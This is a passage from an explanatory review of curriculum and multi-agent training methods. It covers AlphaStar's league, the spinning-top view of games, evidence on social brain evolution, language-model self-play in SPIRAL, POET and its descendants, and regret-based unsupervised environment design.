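The researchers periodically reset the exploiters to make them find new tricks. They also saved copies of all the agents during training, which gave the league almost 900 distinct players after 44 days. When they compared simplified versions of the training, plain self-play produced strong agents that were more likely to lose to their own past versions. The finished AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later improved the exploiters and trained agents to model what their opponent was doing during the game.

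AlphaStar's skill came from human games as well as from competition. It first learned to imitate recorded human games, which was enough to put it above 84% of players. Later training penalized it for straying too far from human play, because random exploration would almost never find the thousands of steps needed to build and use an air force. AlphaStar played its ranked games under an anonymous account, and Vinyals and colleagues note that these games did not measure how well it would hold up against someone who played it repeatedly. Children in a playground normally do play with the same people repeatedly.

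### Games as spinning tops

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, explain why populations help and how large they need to be. They picture a game's possible strategies as a spinning top. Height represents skill, so higher strategies generally beat lower ones. Width represents the number of strategies at the same level that beat one another in cycles. At the bottom are a few strategies that lose to everything, in the wide middle is every kind of mediocre play, and at the narrow tip are the best strategies.

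In a simplified version, the top consists of separate layers, and any strategy in a higher layer beats any strategy in a lower one. For example, a low layer might contain three beginners' styles that beat one another like rock, paper and scissors. An agent that trains against only one of them can win by switching to another style in the same layer, without becoming more skilled. An agent that has to beat all three needs a strategy from a higher layer. The population therefore needs to be about as large as the widest layer that the agents must climb through. Agents that start higher, for example by imitating people as AlphaStar did, can progress with a smaller population.

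The middle of the spinning top, where strategies beat one another in cycles, can be very wide. In Go, two players could use their early moves as a code that tells the other which strategy each is following. They could then look up the two strategies in a table of winners, and the listed loser would resign. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle as long as the number of possible codes. Czarnecki and colleagues use this to prove that Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody would play like this, but a learning algorithm could move through many equally pointless strategies.

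They also created about 1,000 computer players for each of a range of games and simulated learning with populations of different sizes. Small populations kept cycling through strategies that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Once a population passed a critical size, it reached the best strategies in almost every real game, but in some artificial games designed by theorists, no population was large enough. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) tested the idea on real-world chess data and found many of these cycles among players rated between 1300 and 1700, which may be one reason people get stuck there. The population size needed did not always match the size of the largest cycle, so the theory is only a rough guide.

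If games people enjoy do have this spinning-top shape, competition offers a learner many different challenges at middling skill levels and fewer as it nears the highest level. This fits Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues' doubts about two-player zero-sum games. A large population can keep agents improving, but it can't raise the highest skill level the game allows.

### Did rivalry make humans intelligent?

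Researchers who expect more from competition often point to evolution. Nicholas Humphrey (1976) and Robin Dunbar (1998) influentially argued that primates needed large brains mainly to deal with one another. Social life could then set off an arms race, because whenever some members of a group got better at outwitting others, the others needed to become cleverer too. If humans became intelligent this way, a league of competing agents would be a faster version of a process that has already produced intelligence.

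*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) uses a mathematical model to test which mixtures of four challenges would produce human-sized brains and bodies. In the model, a female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. A larger brain lets her learn more skills, which bring in more energy. She may have to use these skills alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against another individual, or with a partner against another pair.

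The best match was about 60% individual challenges against nature, 30% cooperation against nature, 10% competition between groups and roughly no competition between individuals. McElreath (2018) explains in the commentary *Sizing up human brain evolution* why competition contributed so little. Finding food doesn't get harder as an individual gets better at it, but rivals improve too, so extra skill brings in less and less extra energy. Competition in the model tended to produce large brains in bodies that were too small. When it was common enough, individuals sometimes stopped investing in growth and reproduced early. Cooperation made brains smaller, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills.

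The model has serious limits as a test of social intelligence. Skills matter only because they bring in energy, so an ally or a good reputation is worth only the food it provides. McElreath adds that the model leaves out the dynamics of culture and that some of its predictions depend on details such as exactly how skill translates into energy. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) describes a newer version in which large brains are a by-product of selection for fertility. This version reproduces many features of human growth, but it predicts that brain size in one early species, *Homo habilis*, swung between 400 grams and almost a kilogram, which is unlikely.

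Comparisons between living primates are another source of evidence. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, found that fruit-eating species have larger brains than leaf-eating ones after allowing for body size and ancestry, while several measures of social life, such as group size, did not predict brain size. They covered more than 140 species, over three times as many as earlier studies, according to Lab Manager's *Why Are Primates Big-Brained?*

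Defenders of the social explanation replied that the answer depends on what one measures. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 published analyses and found that social life correlates with the absolute size of the brain and the neocortex, its outer layer, while diet correlates with brain size relative to the body. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, concluded that both factors matter. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, also found some support for both, although diet and other ecological factors were the more consistent predictors in primates. The answer may even differ between regions of the same brain. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* found that population density, a stand-in for social demands,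 mattered about as much as daily travel distance for the size of the frontal pole, but had no significant effect on a neighbouring region.

All these correlations leave open whether large groups favour large brains or large brains make large groups possible. On balance, the evidence gives little support to the idea that rivalry between individuals was the main cause of human brain growth. Rivalry can still be useful for training agents, since the hide-and-seek result doesn't depend on how human brains evolved. González-Forero and Gardner also point out that the cooperation in their best-fitting scenario could have shaped how people think without making their brains any larger.

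Their model also produced human-sized brains only when learning continued to bring benefits as individuals became more skilled. Culture could have made this possible by giving the young a large body of knowledge to learn from. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) develop a related theory in which learning drives brain growth. If something like this is right, designers who want to copy human evolution should give at least as much attention to teachers and inherited knowledge, which the hide-and-seek agents lacked, as to rivals.

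### Self-play with language

Language models start with a great deal of human knowledge and can talk to their opponents. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained several of them by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny form of poker) and a simple negotiation game. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move and received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Even the negotiation game was zero-sum, so a deal that benefited both sides could not count as a win for both.

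One model played both sides. The player who moves first in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so a win from that seat is weaker evidence of good reasoning. To correct for this, the researchers kept a running average b of the results for each seat in each game and trained the model on the difference, A = R − b, where R is the result. If the first player averages +0.4, for example, a win counts as +0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning and gave little more than its move.

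Training on the three games improved the models' scores on tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, although the games contained no such questions. The average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on eight of these tests rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised its average to only 39.7%. Habits such as working through a problem case by case appeared in the games and then in the mathematics. Models with more previous training gained much less. One that had already trained on reasoning problems went from 60.4% to 61.8%.

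A changing opponent helped here too. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning none of its games to 62.5% of them, but its improvement on other tasks levelled off once it had learned to exploit that opponent. The self-play model won about half its games against a slightly older version of itself throughout training, but it ended up scoring higher on the reasoning tests.

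The closest thing to a social test was Truth and Deception, a game the models had not trained on, in which one player tries to mislead the other about which of two statements is true. Against the stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained model won 49.6% of its games, the model trained on negotiation won 82.8%, and the model trained only on tic-tac-toe won 79.9%. Tic-tac-toe involves no talking, bluffing or hidden information, so the gain after negotiation training may not reflect a better ability to handle other minds.

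Most of the improvement therefore probably came from something more general, such as following the rules and thinking before answering. The untrained model had plenty of room to improve at both. It won fewer games of tic-tac-toe than a program that moved at random, and it won only 0.2% of its games of Pig Dice, which is largely luck. After any of the three kinds of training, it won more than 97% at Pig Dice.

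Negotiation may still have taught it something extra. When the specialists played one another at Truth and Deception, the negotiation specialist won 55.8% of its games, against 48.7% for the tic-tac-toe specialist and 45.4% for the poker specialist. The advantage is modest, and reputations didn't carry over between games, so a player caught lying lost only that game. Liu and colleagues leave cooperative games to future work, and none of their three training games mixed private and common interests.

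## How does POET evolve environments and agents together?

Self-play changes the opponent but not the game. The hide-and-seek agents stopped finding new strategies once they had exploited what boxes and ramps could do. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) argue in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that any fixed task limits what agents can learn in the long run. Agents that only compete at Go, for example, will never learn to write poetry. Their algorithm, POET, changes the task as the agents improve. It keeps a collection of environments, each with its own agent, and repeatedly makes altered copies of the environments, trains every agent in its own environment, and tries the agents out in one another's.

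### The walker and its obstacle courses

In the 2019 experiment, the environments were obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. The walker has a motor at each hip and knee. A small neural network controls the four motors using 24 measurements, ten of which are distances to the ground and obstacles. At each time step, the walker receives a reward of

130 × (distance moved forward) − 5 × (change in the body's tilt) − 0.00035 × (motor effort),

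or −100 if it falls, which ends the run. The researchers counted a course as solved if the walker reached the far end with a total of at least 230.

A short list of numbers sets each course's stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps, and ground roughness. POET mutates a course by slightly raising or lowering some of these numbers. The first course is flat, and its walker starts with random settings.

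### One cycle, with a rescue

POET copies a course only if its agent scores at least 200 there. It then mutates the copy and tests the same agent on it. POET discards the new course if the agent scores under 50, because the course is probably too hard to learn from, or over 300, because it is too easy. Wang and colleagues call this rule the minimal criterion. They adapted it from an earlier algorithm that evolved mazes and kept only those that some existing agent could solve. POET's rule also accepts courses that no agent can finish yet, as long as an agent makes some progress. In this respect it resembles Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, although POET's agents improve through practice rather than with help.

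POET ranks the remaining courses by novelty. If e(E) is the list of numbers that describes course E, its novelty is the average distance to the five most similar courses so far, E₁ to E₅:

N(E) = ⅕ Σ ‖e(E) − e(Eⱼ)‖.

POET adds the most novel courses first. When the collection is full, it removes the oldest courses to make room, but still uses them to judge novelty.

In a hypothetical POET cycle, agent A scores 310 on flat ground and agent B scores 215 on a course with gaps. Agent C is stuck at 90 on a course with stumps because it shuffles along and stops at the first tall stump.

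1. POET mutates the flat course and the gap course, but not the stump course, whose agent scores too low. A scores 305 on a slightly rougher version of the flat course, which is too easy. B scores 20 on a much rougher version of the gap course, which is too hard. Two other versions of the gap course pass: B scores 140 on one with wider gaps and 75 on one with both gaps and low stumps. If there is room for only one, POET admits the course with gaps and stumps, because it differs more from the existing courses. A copy of B, which we can call D, becomes its agent.
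2. POET trains every agent on its own course. It tries 512 slightly altered versions of the agent's network and shifts the network towards the versions that scored well. After many such steps, D has learned to lift its feet and scores 210. C is still at 90.
3. POET tries every agent on every course, both as it is and after one training step there. On the stump course, A scores 30, B scores 60 and D scores 150. A copy of D therefore replaces C, and with more training it solves the course.

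C was stuck because every small change to its shuffling gait made it do worse. It got the skill it lacked from a course that nobody had designed to prepare it for stumps.

In one POET run, a walker on flat ground learned to move in a half-kneeling position. At iteration 400, POET created a version of the course with small stumps, and a copy of the walker stumbled over them until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred this walker back to the flat course, where it developed a faster, upright gait and eventually scored 349. When the researchers turned transfers off and trained the kneeling walker for 3,000 iterations, it reached only 309.

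### Were the detours necessary?

Wang and colleagues tested whether walkers could learn hard courses directly by training new walkers from scratch on five courses that POET had created and solved. They used the same training method and made five attempts per course. The best score on each course ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far short of the 230 needed to solve it. The walkers had learned to stop in front of dangerous obstacles, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

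A hand-made curriculum did better on the easier target courses. It began with flat ground and raised the obstacles step by step towards the target, moving on whenever the walker scored 200. The researchers graded targets by how many of three thresholds they met: stumps at least 2.4 high, gaps at least 6 wide and roughness of at least 4.5. These were 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times the highest values in a standard "hardcore" version of the task. The curriculum often solved courses that met one threshold but failed on those that met two or three. POET solved courses that met all three, on average about 2,200 iterations after creating them.

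The comparison favours POET in one way, because the researchers chose the targets from courses POET had solved. It might have failed on other courses that were just as hard, and they acknowledge that it can't guarantee a solution to a course chosen in advance. The curriculum also got only as many training steps as POET had used on the target's direct line of ancestors, while POET was training up to 20 agents at once. Each POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

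Comparing POET with and without transfers is more convincing. POET never solved a course that met all three thresholds when transfers were turned off. In each run with transfers, it made roughly 19,000 attempts to replace a course's agent, and about half succeeded.

### What Enhanced POET changed

The original POET could vary only a few kinds of obstacle, up to a maximum size. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) draws the ground with a second small neural network, which takes a horizontal position and outputs the ground's height there. The first networks draw flat ground or simple slopes, and mutations that add nodes and connections produce increasingly irregular landscapes.

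A landscape like this has no gap width or stump height to compare, so the researchers needed another way to measure novelty. They compared courses by how the agents rank on them. Suppose agent C walks with one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but helps it step over stumps (the scores are again invented):

| Course | A | B | C | Ranks, scaled from 0.5 (best) to −0.5 (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
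| Flat | 290 | 260 | 210 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| Slightly rough | 260 | 230 | 190 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| Stumps | 70 | 110 | 180 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 |

The rough course lowers every score but leaves the order unchanged, so its distance from the flat course is 0. The stump course reverses the order, and its distance from the flat course is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. This measure uses no information about terrain, so designers could use it in almost any environment. But on the original obstacles, it took 82% more computation to produce courses as varied and difficult as before.

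The researchers also made transfers stricter. An incoming agent has to beat the best of the current agent's last five scores, both before and after a training step. This reduced the share of attempts that replaced the current agent from about 50% to 22% and saved about a fifth of the computation.

Finally, they proposed a measure of whether such a system keeps making progress, the "accumulated number of novel environments created and solved", or ANNECS. A new environment counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard for all the agents the run has produced so far, and if some agent later solves it. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, while Enhanced POET's was still rising at 60,000, although a little more slowly after 30,000. Two standard training methods, applied directly to courses sampled from the last tenth of these runs, could not solve any of them.

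*General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) points out that the count can be misleading. If an agent struggled with one new maze after another and eventually solved each of them, the count would keep rising, but the agent would still be good only at mazes. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) therefore adds a third condition, that a language model must judge the new task interesting compared with those already solved. Wang and colleagues expect that even their Enhanced POET would eventually run out of obstacle courses that a walker can physically cross. ACCEL, a later method, also mutates environments but selects them by regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own.

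### What would a social POET have to mutate?

POET's courses have two of the five marks of a childlike challenge, because they are graded and depend on what the learners can currently do. But the walker is alone, so all the difficulty is physical. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the reward function would ultimately have to change along with the environment, and left this for future work. That change would matter a great deal in a social version, where each partner's goals are a reward function.

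Imagine that the learner is building a sandcastle and has to share a bucket. POET could mutate four features of this situation in the same way as it mutates the width of a gap:

- The number of partners could go from one to several, so that two of them can side against the third.
- Their goals could drift apart. At first, a partner might get all its reward from the learner's castle. Later it might get half from a moat of its own, for which it also needs the bucket.
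- What each can see could vary. A partner who was behind a wall when the learner moved the bucket will look for it in the wrong place.
- The time they spend together could grow from one game to fifty, so that grabbing the bucket today has consequences tomorrow.

Enhanced POET's measure of novelty might work well for social skills. A generous agent could rank first when it will meet its partner again and last when it plays a stranger only once. Because the rankings differ, the measure would treat these as different challenges, even if nobody had defined generosity.

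Mutating the environment's parameters would not be enough to teach social skills. POET can make a course harder by widening a gap, but playing fifty games with the same partner instead of one changes the task only if the partner remembers earlier games rather than following a fixed script. Similarly, the simulator could deduct points whenever the learner takes a shared bucket out of turn, but that penalty would be one more obstacle, like a stump. Taking turns would be a norm only if the other agents cared about it and objected when the learner broke the rule. Partners would probably need to learn for this to happen, which would make POET's scores much harder to interpret.

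### Why learning partners are hard to score

A stump stays the same height while the walker trains, but a partner that is also learning can change the learner's score even when the learner stays the same. Suppose the learner scores 120 on the day POET admits the sandcastle game. A week later, the partner has learned to reach the bucket first, and the same learner scores 30, so the game would now be too hard. Or the partner may have become so helpful that the learner scores 310 while doing nothing. The original score no longer shows how hard the game is. The ANNECS count has the same weakness, because an agent may no longer be able to solve a game it solved last week.

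It is also unclear whose reward POET's minimal criterion should use when a game has several agents. The criterion needs a single number, but *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) sets out the usual mathematical description of such games, in which each agent receives its own reward at every time step. If POET uses only the learner's reward, a game in which the learner exploits its partner will look like a success. Adding the rewards together hides which agent was responsible for the result.

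Designers could freeze the partners during testing, but this would measure only how well the learner copes with their current behavior. They could also test each learner with several saved versions of each partner, as AlphaStar's league did with opponents. Enhanced POET kept 40 environments active, so trying every agent in every environment takes 1,600 tests. Testing with ten versions of each partner would raise that to 16,000.

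Transfers would also become less reliable. A walker that moves to a new course faces the same stumps as the walker it might replace. But an agent that joins a group of partners is a stranger to them, while the current agent may have spent fifty games earning their trust. The newcomer could fail its first test even if it would have become the better partner within a week. Enhanced POET has a stricter transfer rule, so it would be more likely to reject such an agent.

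### Descendants with more than one agent

Most of POET's descendants avoid these problems by using a single agent. Dharna, Togelius and Soros (2020) used the approach to generate video game levels, and *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) evolved the robot's body as well as its behaviour. In *LLM-POET* (2024), a language model designs terrain for soft robots. In *COvolve* (2026), an environment designer and a policy designer play a zero-sum game, but the agent's task is still to reach a goal. Both designers use a language model to write code.

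Researchers who added other agents have mostly varied which agents are present and where they are placed. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) searched for weaknesses in TiZero, an AI already trained to play simulated football. The search mutated match situations and kept those starting from which TiZero did much worse than another trained team would have. It stored them by the ball's position on a grid of 160 squares, and the weaknesses it found included problems with offside. TiZero was not learning during the search, so its scores did not shift as a learning partner's would. In a system by Hill (2025), an attacker learns to generate increasingly difficult groups of enemies while a team of defenders learns to survive them, so the defenders cooperate only against a common threat.

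Pantè and colleagues argue that POET is difficult to extend to several agents. Their own StarCraft curriculum varies the number and type of troops on each side, using a model that analyzes recordings of the team. A rule like the minimal criterion, applied to the win rate, would have rejected a battle that their team always lost, but only narrowly. They tested the trained teams on three new battles, after further practice on each. On one, the teams won 84% of the time, while no other method in the main comparison got above 4%. On another, they won 53%, hardly better than the 49% achieved by teams trained on randomly chosen battles. The game's built-in AI controlled the enemies throughout, so only the teammates were learning.

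*Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* is closer to social life, but it evolves rules of conduct instead of environments. In a public goods game, players can pay into a common pot that grows and is then shared equally, so each player is tempted to let the others pay. In this 2026 experiment, two factions of language-model agents each followed a written constitution, and an evolutionary search rewrote both constitutions. After 30 generations, both factions' scores had settled at about 0.78.

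The pressure to adapt also depended on how the factions were scored. In other environments, which scored each faction independently, the two scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.088), and neither faction pushed the other to adapt. The researchers restored this pressure by rewarding a lead over the other faction. But an agent rewarded only for its lead has no incentive to help both sides do well, so this solution brings back the kind of rivalry already found in hide-and-seek.

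## How does unsupervised environment design choose the next environment?

POET keeps a new obstacle course if an agent scores between 50 and 300 on it. Its designers picked those limits by hand for one simulated walker, and another game would need different ones. Unsupervised environment design (UED) replaces them with a general rule for choosing the learner's next environment. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term and proposed choosing environments by regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's actual return.

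### Three ways to fill in the blanks

In unsupervised environment design (UED), developers write an environment but leave some of its features open. For a maze, they might fix how the agent moves, how far it sees and what reward it gets for reaching the goal, but not where the walls, the goal and the starting point are.

An underspecified environment is an ordinary reinforcement learning environment plus a set Θ of free parameters. Each setting θ in Θ produces one complete environment, which researchers call a level. In the maze, θ is a list of positions. The setting can also change during an episode, for example if it represents the forces on a simulated robot's joints at each step.

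A program called the teacher chooses θ, and the agent that trains on the resulting levels is the student. Formally, a teacher is a function that takes the student's current policy and returns a probability distribution over settings of θ. The simplest teacher ignores the student and picks θ at random, a method called domain randomization. An adversarial teacher picks the level where the student's return is lowest. A regret teacher picks the level where the student's regret is highest:

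Regret(π, θ) = U_θ(π*) − U_θ(π),

where U_θ(π) is the expected return of the student's policy π on level θ, and π* is the best policy for that level.

Suppose there are only three mazes. In the first, walls surround the goal, so no policy can reach it. The student has already mastered the second. It sometimes solves the third, a winding maze where even the best policy earns slightly less than 1 because the reward shrinks with time.

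| Maze | Best possible return | Student's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The random teacher spends two thirds of the training on mazes from which the student learns nothing. The adversarial teacher always picks the impossible maze, because a return of 0 is the lowest available. The regret teacher picks the learnable maze. Mathematicians had studied the same three rules for decisions in which nobody knows how likely each outcome is. Laplace's rule treats all possibilities as equally likely, Wald's makes the worst possible outcome as good as it can be, and Savage's minimizes the largest possible regret.

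### PAIRED

A regret teacher needs to know the best possible return on a level, and usually nobody does. Dennis and colleagues estimate it by training a second student, the antagonist, alongside the one they care about, the protagonist. Their algorithm is called PAIRED, and each round has four steps:

1. The teacher builds a maze by placing the agent, then the goal, then one obstacle at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times, separately.
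3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. All three programs learn from the result. The teacher and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

The teacher gets no reward for walling off the goal, because both students then score zero. Its reward also favors starting with easy mazes. Suppose the protagonist fails both a short maze and a long one, while the antagonist scores 0.9 on the short maze and 0.6 on the long one because the long one takes more time. The teacher gets more reward for the short maze. Once the protagonist can solve it, the teacher has to find a harder one.

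Dennis and colleagues compare this to Vygotsky's zone of proximal development. The comparison is loose, because nobody helps the protagonist. The antagonist's success shows that a maze is solvable, but the protagonist never sees how the antagonist solved it. Three learning programs take part, but the protagonist is alone in its maze, so all the difficulty it faces there is physical.

The researchers then tested the students on mazes that people had designed. Students trained with PAIRED solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and a harder one called Maze in 18%. Students trained by an adversarial teacher solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and those trained by a random teacher solved neither. In another experiment, the teacher pushed on the joints of a hopping robot. Once the researchers lifted the limits on how hard the teacher could push, the adversarial teacher drove the robot's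 reward to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's teacher kept the task possible.

### The guarantee and its condition

The theory behind regret teachers concerns a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Dennis and colleagues prove that if PAIRED reaches one, and the teacher and antagonist are jointly doing as well as they can against the protagonist, then the protagonist's policy solves

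min over π of max over θ of Regret(π, θ).

A minimax-regret policy is one whose highest regret on any level is as low as possible. If success always earns clearly more reward than failure, and some single policy can solve every solvable level, then a minimax-regret policy also solves every solvable level. This is a much stronger guarantee than a good average score, since a policy can score well on average and still fail completely on a few levels.

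Training is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium, because three programs that keep adapting to one another may never stabilize, as with the rock-paper-scissors players earlier. The estimate of regret is also only as good as the antagonist. If both students always fail at some kind of maze, the estimated regret is zero and the teacher gets no reward for building it.

In practice, the teacher has the hardest task. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* that it must set more than 169 parameters before getting any feedback on a maze, and that the students have changed by the time it designs another. The teacher often settles on a narrow range of designs.

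PAIRED failed in a car-racing game. The teacher found tracks that the antagonist drove well and the protagonist drove badly. Since even simple tracks now produced a large gap between their performances, the teacher made the tracks simpler. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive round tracks that the antagonist found easy. Mediratta and colleagues had some success by adding a bonus for varied behaviour and training the protagonist to imitate the antagonist. With changes like these, PAIRED matched or beat the best methods of the time. Imitation also brings PAIRED closer to Vygotsky's idea of learning from a more capable peer, since the protagonist can now learn from an agent that can already do the task.

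### Saving and editing good levels

A teacher can generate levels at random and keep the useful ones instead of learning to build them, a method called prioritised level replay. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) analyses it as a form of UED. The algorithm stores the levels with the highest estimated regret. In each episode, it either tries the student on a new random level or replays a stored one. According to *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022), the choice of which level to replay depends on its estimated regret and on how old the estimate is, since a level that was hard earlier may be easy now.

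Ordinary level replay trains the student on the new random levels as well as the stored ones. Jiang and colleagues prove that this weakens the guarantee. If returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺ and the student replays stored levels with probability p, its worst regret at equilibrium is within

2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

of the best possible. With returns between 0 and 1 and p = 0.5, this comes to 1, which guarantees nothing. The robust version therefore uses new levels only to estimate regret, and trains the student only on replayed ones.

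Students of the robust version drove significantly better on 20 copies of Formula One circuits than students of the ordinary one, although they learned from only half as much of their driving. In the mazes, both versions of level replay needed less than 250 million steps to beat the results PAIRED reached after 3 billion. So random search with a good filter did better than a teacher trained to build mazes.

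Random search generates each new level without building on earlier good ones. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes ACCEL, which adds mutation of the kind POET uses. After the student has trained on a stored level, ACCEL makes a few small edits, such as adding or removing blocks, and tests the student on the result. It stores the new level if the estimated regret is high enough. Training can start in an empty room, and the mazes become complicated as the edits accumulate.

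ACCEL relies on small edits to an environment having small effects on regret. They often do, but adding a single block can close the only path to the goal and make a useful maze unsolvable. ACCEL discards such mazes, so it can still work when many edits fail.

On mazes much larger than any in training, ACCEL's students succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 25% for robust level replay. Parker-Holder and colleagues also tested ACCEL on POET's walker, where it produced many courses that met all three of POET's thresholds for extreme difficulty, using less than 0.5% as many steps of experience as POET. However, ACCEL aims to train one agent to handle every course, while POET produces a separate specialist for each. ACCEL's agent solved only 12% of randomly chosen extreme courses and had little success on six that POET's specialists had solved.

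### Do the estimates measure regret?

Level replay and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the student's own record. At every step, the student predicts how much reward it will still collect. One common estimate, maximum Monte Carlo, is the student's highest return on the level minus the average of these predictions over the episode. Another, positive value loss, averages how far results exceeded the student's predictions and ignores shortfalls.

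Both estimates can miss the levels that matter most. If a student has never solved a difficult maze and predicts a return of zero, its highest return is also zero. The estimated regret is therefore zero, the same as for an impossible maze.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman et al., 2024) tested the estimates in a simulation of a robot navigating around obstacles. The researchers collected 2,500 levels, with the robot's success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate and had no correlation with how much the robot could still learn. Positive value loss did a little better, but its scores were so noisy that it often favoured levels the robot had mastered. The researchers suspect that the robot's predictions were poor because it could see so little of its surroundings.

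They suggest scoring levels by learnability instead. If the student solves a level with probability p, its learnability is p(1 − p). The first factor is the chance that an attempt succeeds and gives the student something to build on, and the second is the room left for improvement. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns 0. On a solvable level, regret is then 1 − p, and the two scores compare as follows:

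| Success rate p | Regret, 1 − p | Learnability, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Given one level that the student solves a tenth of the time and another that it solves half the time, a regret teacher picks the harder level, because the student falls further short of the best possible score there, while a learnability teacher picks the easier one. Companies that train language models choose tasks much as a learnability teacher does.

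The resulting algorithm, Sampling For Learnability, by default tests the student on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The student then trains on a mixture of these and new random levels until the algorithm tests it again. Students trained this way did better on their own worst levels than students trained with level replay or ACCEL did on theirs, both in the robot simulation and in mazes.

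The problem was the estimates of regret, not regret itself. In the single-robot simulation, Rutherford and colleagues could rule out impossible levels and closely approximate true regret. A teacher that used this approximation did about as well as the learnability teacher. It did badly when they allowed impossible levels again, because it couldn't distinguish levels the robot had not yet solved from impossible ones.

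They also trained four robots together, each trying to reach its own goal without hitting the others. They scored each level by summing p(1 − p) over the robots, and learnability again beat the regret estimates. This is closer to a social setting than a maze is, since the other robots were learning too. But the robots only had to get past one another and didn't need to remember which of them had blocked the way before.

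Learnability applies only to tasks with a clear pass or fail, in environments where the same actions always have the same effects. It also needs many test runs and ignores everything about an attempt except how it ended. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found that learnability did poorly when they added a key and a locked door to the usual mazes. In most random mazes, the student can walk around the door and ignore the key, so it can learn to fetch the key first in only a few.

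Mead and colleagues return to regret with a better estimate, called maximised negative advantage, which measures drops in the student's expected return. If the student was on course for a return of 0.8 and a few steps later for only 0.3, it probably made a mistake, and the drop of 0.5 counts towards the level's regret. A level the student has never solved scores zero. With this estimate, ordinary level replay, which had done very poorly on the key mazes, did better on them than any other existing method they tested. *TRACED* (2025) also tries to approximate regret more closely, while *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability, so researchers have not agreed on one score.

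Mead and colleagues also revived the teacher that learns to build environments. Their teacher adds each part of the maze only when the student is about to see it, so it gets feedback on each part instead of only once at the end. Training took about four times as long as with level replay. But when the grid grew from 13 × 13 squares to 17 × 17 and 21 × 21, this teacher's students did much better than the others, because random search hardly ever produced a maze that required the key.

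### When regret cannot fall

A teacher that chooses environments by regret can choose badly even when it knows the regret exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze with the goal at the end of one arm. The student can't see which arm holds the goal, and earns 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly. It can only guess, so it earns 0 on average. A policy that knew where the goal was would earn 1, so the regret is 1 and practice can't reduce it.

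If the teacher can also choose ordinary mazes, where the best return is 0.9 and failure earns 0, the regret in those mazes is never more than 0.9. The teacher therefore keeps choosing T-mazes, and the student may never learn to solve an ordinary one. Its policy still counts as minimax-regret because its worst-case regret is as small as possible. In other mazes, the guarantee only keeps the student's regret from exceeding that worst case.

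They tested this using a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. The teacher could show the student the answer or hide it, and the stakes were ten times higher when it was hidden. Robust level replay hid the answer almost every time. Its student had almost no practice with visible answers, so it did not learn to pull the correct lever reliably when shown it.

Their solution, the ReMiDi algorithm, works in rounds. It first trains the student on the levels with the highest regret, then keeps the student's behaviour fixed in every situation that could arise on those levels. It sets those levels aside and looks for the highest regret among levels the student can tell apart from them. In theory, each round preserves the worst-case guarantee and can only improve the worst regret on the remaining levels. In the lever game, ReMiDi's student guessed when it had to and was always right when it could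 see the answer.

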